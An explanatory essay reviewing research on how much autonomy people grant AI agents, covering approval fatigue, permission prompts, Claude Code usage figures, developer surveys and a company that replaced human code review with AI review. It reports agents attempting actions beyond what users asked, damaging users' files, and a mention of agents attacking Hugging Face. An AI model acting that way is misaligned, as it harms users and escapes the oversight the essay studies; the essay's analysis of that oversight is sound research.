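In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation in tasks such as controlling drones or air traffic. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the automation did, then calculated how closely that ranking matched people's results, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (exactly the same).

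More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51 on average), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People with more automation also tended to report a lighter workload (−0.24) and to know less about what was going on (−0.29).

The trade-off was steepest where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action, as when medical software goes from offering a diagnosis to recommending a treatment. In the six experiments that covered this step, the correlations were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown, though only some of the six tested a breakdown. The researchers concluded that no middle level gives the benefits without the drawbacks, and that people should keep some part in choosing actions wherever a failure would be serious. This advice is hard to apply to AI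 agents, which normally choose the action and leave the supervisor to approve or reject it.

Most of the participants were students, and the method ranked results without measuring the size of the differences. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same 18 experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace, where behaviour emerges from many interacting parts. The experimenters also assigned the degree of automation, so the results can't show whether people would have kept that degree by choice. They do suggest why an organisation might not keep it, since it would see the benefits of more automation every day but the drawbacks only when something breaks.

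Research on drivers is less uniform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road. The danger of inattention has made Level 3 cars hard to design, but the driving studies don't show that everyone who supervises a partly automated system stops paying attention.

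### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the agent's permission requests, and warns of "approval fatigue", where people stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic responded by offering a mode in which software makes most of the decisions instead.

The 93% approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because a careful reader would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were sensible. Finding out whether people read the requests requires seeing how they respond to bad ones.

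In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. For another group, an AI model reviewed the actions automatically. The last group began by setting standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

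The standing rules gave the worst protection, blocking 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than approval one at a time did. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 people, who faced 245 unrequested actions in total, so about 60% went through, compared with about 40% in the group that judged every action.

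Participants approved these actions within a single simulated day, so they hadn't been worn down by months of approving requests. Some may have liked what the agent proposed, and no one's real money or messages were at stake. Still, the result shows the difference between giving up an intermediate level and keeping it without using the control it provides. Most people chose "ask", which kept them in the approver role that Feng and colleagues describe, but they didn't use that role to keep the agent within its task.

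Professional developers describe checking agents' requests more selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, and about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers suspect is an underestimate. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

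However, 77% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never give it full administrator access. These answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the volunteers partly through their contacts and Reddit. If the answers are roughly accurate, developers are saving their attention for riskier requests, which makes sense as long as they can tell which requests are dangerous.

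In practice, people often can't keep an AI agent at partial autonomy. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with AI agents that handle files. Permission prompts show the command but not its effect, so a request to run an installation script looks routine even though the script may contain any code. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the incidents. In 80, the user had switched on a mode that skips every prompt, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of them per session. These counts show how supervision fails, but not how often. They also don't show whether skipping prompts is more dangerous, since that depends on how much work people do in that mode.

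### How Claude Code users change with experience

The best-known figures on how much autonomy people grant AI agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on usage records from Claude Code, an agent the company sells. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

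Interruptions also became more common with experience. Users with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, where a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. More experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, however, reported the finding under a heading that said experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions are accurate, since the rate almost doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

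It is also unclear how many of the interruptions count as supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, users found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and in smaller shares they had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more input whatever the user's attitude to oversight. The published averages group people by experience, so they don't show whether the users who dropped approvals are the same ones who interrupt.

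Two features of the data exaggerate the movement towards more autonomy. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so users who change the setting can mostly only give it more autonomy. A product that started with approvals off would better show whether people turn them on. People who tried the agent and gave up also drop out of the later figures, leaving those who were happier with it. Even so, more than half of the sessions run by the most experienced users still involved some manual approval.

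Anthropic uses the term "deployment overhang" for the gap between what its models could do alone and what users let them do, and says that the freedom people grant "lags behind" the models' abilities. This description doesn't use a numbered scale, but it treats unused autonomy as a delay. That doesn't fit a developer who approves each change in order to understand the code.

### Code review under a target

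In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can examine before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company, which the paper doesn't name, supplied the data but took no part in the analysis or writing.

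The company came close to its target in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The company made up for the shortage of reviewers mostly with software.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
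| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares don't show that the total amount of human work rose. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from roughly 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. People at this company reviewed more code than before, but the agents' output grew much faster.

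Human reviewers were also a bottleneck. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Late in the period, the company began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, which cut the wait. The sceptics predict this step. The target counted merged changes but not review, so removing human review could only help meet it, and this pressure didn't depend on an autonomy scale.

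It is harder to say whether the company lost anything. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and the share that got merged hardly moved. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they caution that these measures would miss undetected faults, outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company's choice was sensible if the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch, but if they don't, the harm may take years to appear. Conditions at the company were also unusually favourable, with no limits on AI spending and many new projects, so other firms may move more slowly.

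### Counting human involvement upwards

Usage records show what people do with the products and targets they have, which may not be what they want. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked workers directly, with a scale that runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. Their Human Agency Scale rates how much a task needs a person:

- **H1:** The agent does the task entirely by itself.
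- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to do its best.
- **H3:** The person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent needs human input to complete the task.
- **H5:** The agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

They contrast this with the SAE driving levels, which they consider "AI-first", and say that a higher level is not inherently better. They think developers should build fully autonomous agents for the tasks that suit H1.

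Because the numbers are reversed, a task may go from H4 to H2 as agents improve, and few people would see a falling number as a goal. The scale also rates tasks, not machines, which probably matters more. A manufacturer can advertise a Level 4 car, but no one can sell an H2 agent as an upgrade, because H2 describes how much human help a particular task needs.

The reversal could also mislead people, because "human agency" sounds desirable and readers may take H5 for the best level despite the caveat, much as they took SAE's numbers for a ranking. Shao and colleagues didn't ask workers the same questions using a conventional scale, so their survey can't show whether the direction of the numbers affects the answers.

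Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks, and 52 AI specialists rated how much human involvement the same tasks required. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the occupations. Workers preferred more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the remaining quarter or so. On 46.1% of tasks, workers' average answer favoured having AI do the whole task, and the most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work.

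Shao and colleagues treat these ratings as preferences, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who chose H3 may have wanted a partnership, or may have doubted that an agent could do the task alone. The reason affects whether the preference will last. Among the 28% of participants who voiced fears or negative feelings about AI in their work, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, and that objection should weaken as agents improve. Others feared for their jobs or missed the human element, and better agents won't resolve those concerns. Workers might also keep preferring H3 because it can produce better results. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, people and agents working together outperformed agents alone on certain tasks, including some that the agents could complete by themselves.

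The workers who answered the survey don't usually decide how much autonomy an agent gets. Shao and colleagues used an AI model to match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in the survey. They found no significant difference in the number of companies per task between tasks workers wanted to hand over and those they didn't. The matching is rough, but the result gives no sign that investment follows workers' wishes.

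### Drift or informed trust

One interpretation of this evidence is that partial autonomy is a stage on the way to full autonomy. People grant an agent more freedom as they get used to it, organisations replace human checks when volume rises, and the remaining human approvers approve too much. The code review figures and Yan's experiment fit this interpretation best, as does the wider traffic to Anthropic's models from its customers' software. There, humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, where one might want more supervision. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. It also warns that its estimates, which Claude produced, tend to overstate human involvement.

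On the other reading, users learn what an agent can do, trust it accordingly, and can withdraw that trust. Anthropic's records of its own staff fit this reading. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Intervening less is reasonable if the agent fails less. However, the figures cover only Anthropic employees using Anthropic's own product, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

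Trust that depends on circumstances also fits the second reading. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of developers were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 69% said that they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. An agent that asks for clarification when it needs it could make an intermediate level easier to keep, because a person doesn't have to watch every step.

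The two readings differ on whether autonomy ever comes back down, and there is little evidence on that. In Anthropic's data, the length of the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The decline probably wasn't due to people withdrawing trust, since Anthropic suggests it came from an influx of new users and a return from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. OpenAI did pull back in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so a developer can do this after a public failure. For ordinary users, a better test would be to follow individuals after an agent deletes the wrong files, and record how many turn approvals back on and for how long. Anthropic can link sessions in Claude Code, so it could run that test on records it already has.

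Nearly all the usage data also comes from programming, where people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift from approving to monitoring to be slower, or to take a different form, in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, computer programmers were among the 16 occupations in which specialists judged that most tasks needed no human involvement. So far, then, researchers have measured movement towards autonomy in a field where they had most reason to expect it.

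Trust may also become harder to withdraw the longer it lasts. Suppose the company that He and colleagues studied decided that people should again comment on 39% of pull requests. At the new volume, its reviewers would have to comment on nearly twice as many pull requests as they do now, and each of them already handles about twice the earlier load. The company could do this, but it would have to hire reviewers or merge less code, which would mean giving up the target.
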